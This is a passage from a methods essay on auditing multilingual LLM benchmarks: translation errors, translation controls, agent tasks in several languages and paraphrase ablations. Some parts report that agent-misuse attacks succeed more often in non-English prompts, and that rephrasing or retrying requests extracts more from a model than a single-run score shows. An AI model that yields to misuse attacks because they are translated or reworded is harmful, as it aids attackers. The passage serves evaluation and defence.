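The average gap measured on Belebele would be 1.1 points with the machine translation and 4.7 with the human translation. In Tamil, the gaps are 6.2 and 15.3 points.

Du and colleagues think the machine translations are easier because they stay close to the English. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that is consistent with this, in which the machine kept close to the source while the human translator reordered words and split sentences. But the human translations may contain more errors, as MGSM's did. In that case the machine version is the better measure, and the lower scores on the human version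 reflect translation errors rather than a weakness in the models. Du and colleagues did not mark the errors in both versions, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

The same doubt applies to the repaired MGSM, since Gemini wrote the new translations. Some of the 8.4 points that GPT-5 gained in French may come from more English-like wording, although errors like the ones in German clearly needed correcting.

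The effect also depends on the translator. The paired comparison used one language model and 100 items per test and language. In *MultiLoKo*, machine translation lowered every model's average score, by up to 5.8 points, compared with human translation. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Translate with human translators on MMLU. Models generally did better on the human version in French, but in Yoruba GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine version. So a tester has to measure the effect of machine translation on a sample rather than correct scores by a fixed number of points.

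The evidence is thinner for safety tests. Du and colleagues included PolyGuardPrompts, in which a model judges whether a request is harmful. Accuracy fell by 4.4 to 7.5 points in the eight languages where the translations came from the dataset's creators. In the five languages where Du and colleagues used a language model to translate, it fell by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four and by 6.8 in Tamil. The two groups contain different languages, so the translations may not be the reason for the gap.

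### Correct translations that assume local knowledge

Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators read 2,850 MMLU questions in English, 50 from each subject, to find out how many depend on local knowledge. At least three annotators judged each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if a majority of them thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

That was true of 28% of the questions. Of those tied to a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The 28% figure varied by subject, from 68% in the humanities to none of the sampled questions in computer security or clinical knowledge. Local knowledge is therefore unlikely to distort a textbook-style test of hacking or biology much, but it could distort a task that involves a country's regulations or suppliers.

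Cultural assumptions that remain after translation are a bigger problem for alignment evaluations. Every sampled question in MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" counted as culturally sensitive, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. A Swahili translation is still about American morality, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a moral question from someone in Tanzania.

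Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models on the sensitive questions and on the rest, then compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. On average, 5.7 models changed places on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference arises because the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive questions also come mostly from the humanities, where some models may be stronger for reasons unrelated to culture. Still, reporting the two groups separately takes no extra work once someone has labelled the items, and it shows whether a gap comes mainly from the sensitive ones.

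### Tests written in the language from the start

A test written in the target language has no translation errors, so comparing it with a translated test can show how often the translated one would have led to a different conclusion. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translated MMLU with native tests in seven pairings, covering 29 models and five Nordic and Baltic languages. The closest match was with a Swedish test built from university entrance exams and licensing exams for doctors, dentists and pharmacists, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 means the same order). The worst match was with SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events, with a correlation of 0.51.

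Strong models do well on most tests, so some agreement between translated and native scores is inevitable. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score helped to predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and how well it read the language. It clearly did in four pairings, and the evidence was weaker in two. The translated score added nothing detectable for SwedishFacts, but this was the only test with open answers instead of multiple choice, so the format may be part of the reason.

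Two sets of questions can rank models the same way but give them different scores. *MultiLoKo* includes questions about local facts that people wrote separately for each language. A model's score in a language could differ by up to 22 points between these questions and ones translated from English, yet the ranking of the models by average score stayed the same. The two sets were therefore interchangeable for choosing a model, but not for deciding which language needs work.

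Most models in that study also did better on local questions in the original language than in English translation. The average advantage was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. This gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's worry that English tests understate what a model knows, although the questions cover Wikipedia facts, not dangerous techniques.

Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports on a study in which researchers at Alibaba and their academic partners examined 2,024 benchmarks. Native tests agreed better with human judgements of models than translated ones did, and human translations agreed better than machine translations. That favours native tests for predicting user satisfaction, but it matters less for a test of one technical skill. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*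 (2026), scores on a translated mathematics competition matched users' preferences poorly but correlated at 0.94 with scores on an English one, which is a good result if the test is meant to measure mathematics.

### An order for the audit

This evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks and a few tests of harmful-content detection, and none of it from an audit of a translated test of hacking or weapons knowledge. The checks should carry over to such tests, but human review will cost more. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) paid native speakers $15 an hour to rate translations of cultural questions, at about two hours per subset, and dropped the items with low ratings. A bilingual chemist whom a developer trusts with sensitive material will charge far more.

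The list below starts with the parser because its mistakes make good translations look bad and send the translators to the wrong items. Apart from that $15 rate, the costs are rough estimates for a test of about 250 items. Step 5 includes a sample of items that no earlier check has flagged, which is the only way to catch errors like the "Thursday" one. Even if 50 sampled items are all clean, up to about 6% of the unflagged items could still contain errors.

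| Step | What to do | Cost | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 20 wrong answers per language in full, then rescore everything with a parser that handles local digits and separators | An hour or two per language, no new model runs | The right answer is in the text but got no credit |
| 2 | Compare the numbers in each item across languages with a script | Half a day, including false alarms | A number is missing, added or changed |
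| 3 | List the items that most models solve in English and fail in translation | Minutes, if the results exist | Several models give the same "wrong" answer |
| 4 | Reread the English of items that models fail in every language | A few hours of a subject expert's time | Two answers are defensible, or the key doesn't follow from the question |
| 5 | Have a native speaker who knows the subject compare the flagged items, and 50 unflagged ones, with the English | About $30 per language for general material, far more for specialist material | The meaning differs, especially in an unflagged item |
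| 6 | Have three people mark the items that need local knowledge | About a day each | The gap is mostly in the marked items |
| 7 | Repair the items and score old and new versions with both parsers, in English too | One more run per language | The gap shrinks by more than a few items |
| 8 | If a language model did the translating, have a person translate 100 of the items | A professional translator's fee and a short run | The two versions give different scores; check both for errors before choosing one |
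| 9 | Compare the results with a native test of the same skill | Little if one exists; otherwise the most expensive step | The two tests rank the models differently |

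## Translation controls that separate understanding a question from having the skill

After Peter and colleagues repaired MGSM, GPT OSS 20B still scored 18 points lower in Swahili than in English. The model may have misread the Swahili, reasoned less well after reading it, or solved the problems but garbled its answers. Translation controls help tell these explanations apart by adding test conditions that keep the items the same and change only the languages used from question to answer.

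### The conditions to run

With Swahili as the target language, a tester would run the same items in five ways:

1. The English originals.
2. The Swahili translations.
3. A round trip, in which a translator turns the Swahili items back into English and the model answers the result.
4. Translate first, in which the model gets the Swahili item and writes out an English translation before solving it.
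5. Mixed languages, in which the tester sets the language of the question, the reasoning and the answer separately, for example an English question with Swahili reasoning and an English answer.

The translation back into English needs to be made in a new request that leaves out the English original, because otherwise the translator can copy it. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark covering 29 languages, does this.

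Suppose a model scores 80% on the originals, 76% on the round trip, 74% when it translates first and 62% in Swahili. These scores are invented. The 18-point gap between English and Swahili then splits into three parts:

| Difference | Points | Likely cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original minus round trip | 4 | Translation changed the meaning of some items | Errors or repairs on the way back into English |
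| Round trip minus translate first | 2 | The model translates worse than the outside translator | The Swahili text still in view, an answer in Swahili, chance |
| Translate first minus Swahili | 12 | The model has trouble working directly from Swahili | Extra reasoning steps, repaired items, a switch to reasoning in English |

About 4 points of the 18-point gap are associated with translation damage, translating first recovers 12, and 2 remain. The parts would add up to the full gap whatever the scores were, so their sum is not evidence that the causes are correctly identified.

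The first figure is an estimate because a round trip translates the items twice, while the Swahili items were translated only once. If each direction lowers the score by 2 points, translation errors explain only 2 points of the 18-point gap. But the return translation can also repair errors, just as most models read "Thursday" as "Tuesday" in the German MGSM item. Suppose the Swahili translation lowers the score by 7 points, and the return translation lowers it by 1 more but regains 4 by repairing errors. The round trip again shows a loss of 4, although faulty Swahili accounts for 7 points of the gap. Some of the 12 points recovered by translating first would then also come from repairs, since the model can correct errors as it translates.

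Clear instructions seem to limit such repairs. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, models told to translate faithfully mostly reproduced awkward phrasing rather than smoothing it out. Low-resource languages were a worse problem. The usual standard for a usable translation is a quality score of 80 out of 100, and leading open models scored above 88 on chains of widely used languages but below 50 on chains of low-resource ones. When the translator is that weak, a round trip mainly measures the translator's ability, and having a native speaker check a sample is more informative.

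Small remaining differences also need to be checked against chance. On a 250-item test, a 2-point difference is five items. If 12 items were answered correctly only in one condition and 7 only in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 points.

### Giving the model the correct reading

A tester who has the English originals can test understanding without a translator. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave models a question in Swahili, then started the model's reasoning for it with the English original, worded as if the model had understood the question that way. In a second change, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply, to catch models that solve a problem and then report it badly. They also tried supplying a translation by GPT-4.1 in place of the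 original. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that scored 96.5% in English on these easy mathematics problems, had the following results in Swahili:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Swahili question only | 29.3% |
| Answer taken from the reasoning | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1's English translation supplied | 85.3% |
| Original English supplied | 88.0% |
| Original English supplied, answer taken from the reasoning | 90.1% |

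The two changes may overlap, so Kang and colleagues average what each adds alone and what it adds when the other is already in place. For understanding, that gives

½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55 points,

and for the final reply

½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25 points.

They attribute the remaining 6.4 points of the 67.2-point gap to reasoning. Understanding accounts for 87% of the gap. On the hardest problems, the same calculation attributes 86% of a 25-point gap to understanding, which is nearly the same share.

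Supplying the original English also bypasses any errors in the Swahili translation, so this "understanding" share could include the effect of those errors. The GPT-4.1 result suggests that the effect is small. GPT-4.1 worked from the Swahili alone, and its English translations brought the score within 2.7 points of the score with the originals. The Swahili must therefore have kept nearly all the necessary meaning, unless GPT-4.1 corrected many of the errors.

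The share attributed to reasoning is less trustworthy, because it includes everything the two changes didn't fix. In German, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points below English, and supplying the original English question recovered only about 2 points. The test problems overlap with MGSM, in which some German questions contradict the answer key, so part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with reasoning. The small loss in the final reply also doesn't apply to every test, because the answers here were numbers. A model that can write "16" in a Swahili sentence may still be unable to write a usable laboratory protocol in Swahili.

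A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it understood the question. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that models often express doubt about a question's wording in their reasoning and then answer confidently. But when Kang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini identify misunderstandings from the reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 72% for Qwen3-4B and 52% for GPT OSS 20B, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 86% and 75%, respectively.

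Sorting errors by hand can also mislead if it includes problems the model would have failed in English. Those errors lower both its English and translated scores, so they don't add to the gap. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* reports that a much larger Qwen model's errors on translated competition mathematics were mostly mistakes in logic, and that in French, Russian and Thai all of them were. This need not contradict the Swahili results, because the researchers sorted every error. To explain a gap, a tester should sort only the items that the model solves in English and fails in translation.

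### Changing the language of the reasoning

Kang and colleagues let the models reason in their default language, which was mostly English. In *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues instead set the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I will start thinking in Swahili". On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B scored 53.6% with both question and reasoning in English. It averaged 29.2% when only the questions were in Swahili or Telugu, and 2.0% when only the reasoning was in those languages.

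The questions were in English, so misreading can't explain the last figure. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning skipped intermediate results, used quantities in the wrong order and sometimes repeated itself until the model reached its length limit. The loss was much smaller in languages with plenty of text, such as French and Chinese, where the average score was 44.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern, scoring 50.4% when it reasoned in English and 12.8% when it reasoned in Swahili or Telugu.

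This loss appears when a tester requires reasoning in the target language, and would rarely occur otherwise. *Language Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models think mainly in English or Chinese whatever the language of the question, and default to English for Swahili and Telugu. A capability test should therefore not specify the reasoning language. A tester who does specify one has to check that the model reasoned in it. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a study of 18 languages in which models followed a language instruction far more reliably in the final answer than in the reasoning before it.

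The same design suits alignment evaluations. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked nine models whether the narrator of a moral dilemma had acted wrongly. They used 847 disputes from an English-language forum and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, and ran every combination of English and Chinese for the story and the reasoning. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language. Comparing all-English runs with all-Chinese ones, as most evaluations do, would have combined the two effects.

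Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google Translate and found a similar ratio, so the first translator is unlikely to be the cause. Their instructions could be, because they told the model to be "a native Chinese speaker", which may have evoked a persona as well as a language. They also observed only the written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the verdict. Two other models did not reason in Chinese at all. In a test of values, these shifts and differences in refusal rates are part of the result, so a tester should not adjust them away.

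### Puzzles that leave little room for translation error

Every comparison so far depends on the quality of the translated items. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids that problem by generating puzzles from a few short templates. In one puzzle, the model has to work out a merchant's final wealth from a series of trades listed out of order. In another, it follows a sequence of keys from room to room. A prompt uses about five templates on average, so native speakers could check every template in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. People and rooms have labels such as "A1234" instead of names, the formatting instructions stay in English, and a program checks the answers.

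Jain and colleagues ran four models on five kinds of puzzle at 20 levels of difficulty, using about 140,000 prompts. On the easiest puzzles, every model scored close to 100% in every language, which would hardly be possible if a template had garbled the rules. On the hardest, scores fell towards zero in every language. Gaps between languages appeared at the levels in between. On puzzles with about 670 rooms, Gemini 3 Flash scored 86% in English and 32% in Hindi. On puzzles with about 120 trades, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 88% in English and 27% in Arabic. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored up to 25 points higher in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest path through a network of friends.

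For the two Gemini models, the researchers added a control much like the round trip. They translated the templates of the worst-scoring languages back into English, which preserved at least 95% of the original words, and the scores did not change significantly. Differences in how much the models reasoned in each language did not generally explain the gap either, since the amount of reasoning was significantly related to the size of the gap in only two of 20 combinations of model and puzzle.

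A small difference in reliability can produce this pattern. Suppose a model makes an error on one step in 1,000 in English and one in 200 in Hindi, and any error makes the final answer wrong. It scores 99% and 95% on ten-step puzzles, 82% and 37% on 200-step puzzles, and 5% and almost zero on 3,000-step puzzles. The scores that Jain and colleagues measured fall more abruptly, but they also show that equal scores on short tasks don't rule out a large gap on longer ones. Controls are most informative at a difficulty where the model scores in the middle of the range.

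The headline gaps are also maximums. Gemini 3 Flash's gap in Hindi is 53 points at its widest but averages 23 over the whole range of difficulty. *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy drops of more than 50% for most of the ten models tested, on questions they answered almost perfectly in English. But the researchers had selected those questions by repeatedly adding distracting text and keeping the versions that widened the gap. When they translated the same starting questions into Chinese, Japanese, French and German without adding anything, none of the questions exposed such a weakness. Figures like these show that a weakness exists but don't measure how common it is.

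### Missing knowledge or less consistent answers

A model that fails in Hebrew may be unable to access the knowledge in Hebrew, or it may have access but answer less consistently. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that inconsistency is the main cause. Suppose a model gives the right year 90% of the time in Hindi and 40% of the time in Hebrew, with its wrong Hebrew answers spread roughly evenly over 20 other years. Scoring single answers gives a 50-point gap. If the tester asks 30 times and takes the most common answer, the model is right almost every time in both languages. If the model usually gave the same wrong year in Hebrew, the most common answer would still be wrong.

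Piratla and colleagues asked five models each question ten times. Some questions tested facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and others were multiple-choice questions that mixed languages. The more answers they combined, the more closely the results agreed across languages. They estimate that the errors were scattered for 90% to 95% of the questions. The estimate for the Wikipedia facts relies on software that judges whether answers have similar meanings and may treat two nearby years as alike, but the researchers also used a program to extract years and compare them exactly. Answers agreed across languages more often when the model was confident in the original language, as the argument predicts.

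Proper names caused much of the loss. Keeping them in their original spelling inside the translated question removed about two-thirds of it for Gemini 2.0 models. *XLGoBench* contains no names, so its gaps must have another cause.

That doesn't put the two studies in conflict, and three researchers worked on both. *XLGoBench* shows that gaps exist where translation errors are unlikely. The variance argument concerns what kind of errors make up a gap, and a model that makes random errors more often in Hindi would produce the gaps that *XLGoBench* found. To check whether the errors are random, a tester could run each mid-difficulty puzzle 30 times in each language and compare the most common answers. The variance account extends to long reasoning if the gap closes, but not if the Hindi runs keep arriving at the same wrong room.

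Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that the account is limited, because they tested only recall of knowledge, in languages the models had seen plenty of. They would expect a model that cannot understand a question to give consistently wrong answers, and Qwen3-4B's failures in Swahili look more like that. A tester can therefore expect repetition to help in well-covered languages and translation to help in the others.

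The distinction matters for dangerous capabilities because a malicious user can ask many times. Someone who can check each attempt, for instance by running an exploit, needs only one success. A single-run score in a language where the model is inconsistent will understate what such a user can get.

### Translating first or answering directly

Whether translating a question first helps depends mostly on how well the model already reads the language. Kang and Kim compared Qwen3-4B's direct answers to easy mathematics questions with its answers after GPT-4.1 had translated the questions. Piratla and colleagues had models translate factual questions and then answer in the original language, and counted a success only when the model was right in both the source and target languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested whether machine translation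 helps models judge claims.

| Study | Model and language | Direct | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Kim | Qwen3-4B, Yoruba | 8.5% | 78.4% |
| | Qwen3-4B, Swahili | 32.5% | 84.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B, Korean | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| Piratla and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 12 languages | 23.7 | 36.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 languages | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| | GPT-5, 12 languages | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* | Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% |
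| | Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% |

Translation gains are very large in low-resource languages and small or absent where the model already did well. *No One Fits All* (2026) found the same pattern on two multilingual exams. But translation rarely closes the gap fully. The Llama model in the fact-checking study scored 80% in English, about 30 points higher than on translated Romanian.

These results come from small open models and the leading models of 2025. Newer models read more languages well, so translating first probably helps them in fewer languages, but a tester can measure this on the model being evaluated. Translating every question roughly doubled the cost per question in Kang and Kim's test. They also trained Qwen3-4B to call the translator only when it needed to. The trained model translated 20% of the questions and averaged 54.4% across four tests, compared with 55.4% for the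 original model with every question translated.

The choice of translator also matters. When GPT-4.1 translates, the score reflects the combined abilities of Qwen3-4B, the model under test, and a much stronger model. That score is the right one for estimating what a Yoruba speaker with a free translation program could achieve, but it is weak evidence of how well Qwen3-4B reads Yoruba. To support a claim about the most a model can do, a tester should report results from both methods and name the translator.

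### Agent tasks in several languages

Long tasks with tools are closer to what dangerous-capability evaluations measure. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated the instructions for 805 such tasks into eleven languages and left the web pages, code and tools in English. The tasks came from four benchmarks: GAIA (finding things out with a browser and documents), SWE-Bench (fixing software), MATH (hard mathematics problems) and ASB (resisting attempts to make an agent misuse its tools).

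When prompts were translated from English, scores fell by an average of 12 points on GAIA, 1.3 on SWE-Bench and 0.1 on MATH. On ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded rose by 14.6 points. The loss was larger when more of the prompt was translated. GAIA questions are nearly all ordinary prose, while SWE-Bench prompts are mostly code and MATH prompts are mostly formulas, and the translators left code and formulas unchanged.

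That trend rests on only four benchmarks, which differ in much more than their share of prose. The pattern stayed the same when Hofman and colleagues gave all the agents the same underlying model, so differences between models don't explain it. The GAIA agent also lost almost nothing when they ran it on MATH, so it isn't generally poor at other languages. Neither check separates the amount of prose from the kind of task. Interpreting a loosely worded request may be harder in another language than doing algebra, even if the two prompts contain equal amounts of prose.

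*MAPS* also includes a translate-first condition, in which the prompts went back into English before the agent saw them:

| | English | Other languages | Translated into English first | Agent decides whether to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, tasks solved | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42% | 40.9% |
| ASB, attacks that succeed | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% | 43.3% |

On GAIA, translating the questions into English recovered about 6 of the nearly 12 points lost. This recovery seems to be better evidence that the agent had trouble working from instructions in other languages than that the translations were faulty. Hofman and colleagues link it to faulty translations because it is close to the 5.8% of sampled items that native speakers could not confidently answer. But translating a faulty Hindi question into English usually leaves it faulty, so faulty questions should mostly explain the 5 or so points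 that were not recovered, and probably not all of those. The agent solves fewer than half of the GAIA tasks in English, so making 5.8% of them unanswerable would lower its score by less than 3 points.

If the trend holds more widely, translating the instructions should lower scores only slightly on a hacking test made up of code and command output, and more on a test of laboratory advice. *MAPS* tested neither skill. A direct test would keep the hacking tasks fixed and translate more of the prose at each step to see whether the score falls. It would start with only the instructions, then add the documentation, and then the error messages.

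## Rewording the questions to see whether the score holds

A tester can also look for a language confound entirely in English with a paraphrase ablation, which reruns the test with the questions reworded but their meaning unchanged. If the score drops from 80% to 65%, part of the 80% depended on the phrasing. The check needs no translators, and it shows how much scores vary with rewording, which Sakhawat and colleagues would compare with the gap between languages.

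### Running a paraphrase ablation

The most detailed procedure comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026). They tightened it in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (October 2026). Steps 2 to 4 below are theirs, except for the rule about which model does the rewriting. Steps 1 and 5 are extra precautions, and step 6 makes routine the repeated runs that they used in one experiment.

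1. Decide which text to change: each question, or the instructions that all the questions share. Leave numbers, units, answer options and the answer format alone.
2. Have a language model write the new versions, asking for a particular change each time, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. The writer should come from a different family than the model under test, so that the new text isn't in the tested model's own style. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, took this precaution.
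3. Discard near-copies. Faghih and colleagues dropped versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original.
4. Have two other models judge independently whether each new version asks exactly the same thing, and keep it only if both agree.
5. Have a specialist solve a sample of the new versions without seeing the originals or the answer key.
6. Run the original and every new version several times with the same settings.

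The strictness of step 4 affects the result. In July, Faghih and colleagues first used one judge model and a small program that tests whether two sentences imply each other. People agreed with the verdict on 92.4% of the question pairs from GSM8K, and on about 97.7% once a second judge model also had to approve. With the stricter check, the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1's result with the original wording differed from its usual result fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. So about a third of that model's apparent sensitivity to wording probably came from rewordings that had changed the question. For several weaker models, the share barely changed.

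Two questions can have the same meaning but differ in difficulty. "Which enzyme copies DNA into RNA?" and "Which polymerase transcribes DNA into RNA?" have the same answer, RNA polymerase, but the second question includes half of it. A judge model that compares only meaning may well accept both. To catch such cases, a tester can run a few reference models and have a person reread any version on which they all do much better or much worse than on the original. Discarding those versions automatically would be a mistake because the models may share a real weakness in handling certain phrasings.

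The number of wordings needed per item depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate an average score, the tester can use half the items and ask each in two wordings, which takes as many queries as one ordinary run. Faghih and colleagues found this about as precise as ordinary accuracy on five of their six benchmarks. Finding out which items a model gets right however they are phrased takes more wordings, and Faghih and colleagues required at least five per item.

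### Three scores from the same answers

Let *a* be the share of wordings under which a model gets an item right. Accuracy averaged over wordings is the mean of *a* across all items. The tester can also report the share of items right under every wording (*a* = 1) and the share right under at least one (*a* > 0). Here are two invented models on five items with four wordings each:

| | Model A | Model B |
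|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| Item 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Item 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Item 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Item 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Accuracy averaged over wordings | 60% | 60% |
| Right under every wording | 40% | 60% |
| Right under at least one wording | 80% | 60% |

Model B is the better choice for an automated process that asks once and acts on the reply, but an attacker who can test each answer gets more out of model A, because rephrasing a failed request eventually works on four out of five items. A dangerous-capability evaluation should therefore report the share of items the model gets right under one or more wordings, at least where attackers can recognise a success. For refusals, the matching figure is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses under every wording.

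Differences like the one between models A and B are common. In the October study, 118 pairs of models had averages within 2 points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead when success on any one of five wordings was enough, and the other was ahead when all five had to succeed. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on the all-five score and 9.3 points behind on the any-of-five score.

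Both of these scores change with the number of wordings. Adding a wording can only lower the share right under every wording and raise the share right under at least one, so two models are comparable only at the same number. If one model faced ten wordings and another five, the tester can calculate what a random five of the ten would have given. For an item right under *c* of *m* wordings, the chance that *k* randomly chosen wordings are all right is

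C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. An item right under 8 of 10 wordings adds 56 ÷ 252, or 0.22, to the all-five score.

Guessing inflates the share of items a model gets right under at least one wording. A model that knows nothing and guesses afresh each time among four options will get an item right under at least one of five wordings 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), so this score is reliable only for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. Faulty rewordings lower the share of items a model gets right under every wording. If 2.5% of rewordings are faulty and the faults fall at random, 18% of items with eight rewordings will contain at least one.

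### Separating wording from chance

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, a tester can compare how often two answers to the same wording disagree (one right, one wrong) with how often answers to two different wordings disagree. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under wording A and 30% under wording B. Two answers to A disagree 18% of the time and two answers to B disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. An answer to A and an answer to B disagree 66% of the time. Subtracting the average from this gives 0.36, which is the square of the gap between the two success rates (0.9 − 0.3). The result would be zero if the wording had no effect.

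Faghih and colleagues made this comparison with four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed significantly more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time under the same wording and 17.2% under different ones. By the rule above, that difference of 0.106 corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 points (its square root) between the model's success rates on two wordings of a question.

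In the same experiment, spreading five attempts over five wordings, rather than repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. An evaluation that gives a model many attempts at a single wording will therefore tend to understate what a persistent user can get from the model.

Rewording the shared instructions calls for different arithmetic, because one unlucky phrase can push every item in the same direction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts a method that psychologists use to plan tests. Leaving out interactions, the variance of a score is roughly

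*I*/*n* + *W*/*v* + *R*/(*nvr*)

for *n* items, *v* versions of the instructions and *r* runs of each combination, where *I*, *W* and *R* are the variances due to items, instructions and chance. Adding items does nothing to the middle term. On MMLU that term was small: accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the instructions, and everything to do with their wording made up 2.7% of the variance. Messing also found that asking every question three times in one wording was a poor use of the budget. Its error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of a plan that added new questions first and new instructions once the questions ran out.

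Running each wording several times matters more when answers are open-ended. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), chance accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance when models thought up uses for plastic bottles. Comparing two wordings of a persuasion task on one answer each would therefore give little evidence of whether the wording affects the score.

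### How much scores fall on ordinary benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had a language model write five rewordings of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. They built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one of the six wordings of every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than the middle half of their mixed-version scores, 5 scored within that range and 1 scored below it. If the original wording were no easier for the models than the rewordings, only about a quarter of them should have scored above that range.

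The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is only weak reassurance, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and losing a few points can't reorder models that far apart. In 24% of the 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in the October study, the more accurate model had the smaller share of items that it answered correctly in every wording. A stable ranking also doesn't help someone who compares a single model's score with a fixed threshold.

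Consistent answers are not evidence of skill either. Among smaller models, Lunardi and colleagues found that the more consistent ones were less accurate, and they could not fully explain why. Their results suggest that the weakest models may have picked the same option every time. The six weakest have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is what a model would get by doing that.

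The July study tested 13 models on open-answer questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Average accuracy across all wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3. Faghih and colleagues stress that many changes on individual questions are not visible in this average. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and when they took its most common result across wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

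Some of those changes matter less than others, because the factual benchmarks scored answers as right, wrong or not attempted, and a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counted as a change. Qwen3-1.7B got 1.1% of another benchmark, SimpleQA, right, but its results varied on 47% of the questions, so nearly all of that variation must have been between wrong answers and no answer. The October study counts only right and wrong. For the median model, the share of questions whose outcome depended on the wording was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, 20% to 24% on the mathematics and tool-use benchmarks, and 6% on SimpleQA, where most models fail under any wording.

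On GSM8K, all 13 models in the July study lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points, whether they started at 63% or 95%. The loss was so even that the rewordings may be faulty, since people disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the pairs. Taking each model's most common result removed most of the loss, as it would if each question had one or two bad versions among many good ones.

### Whether models had memorised the original wording

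Benchmark questions circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training and recall the answers when given the same wording. In that case, a lower score on reworded questions would mean that the original score was too high and that the reworded score is the better measure of skill. Alternatively, the model may have the skill but answer incorrectly when questions are phrased in certain ways.

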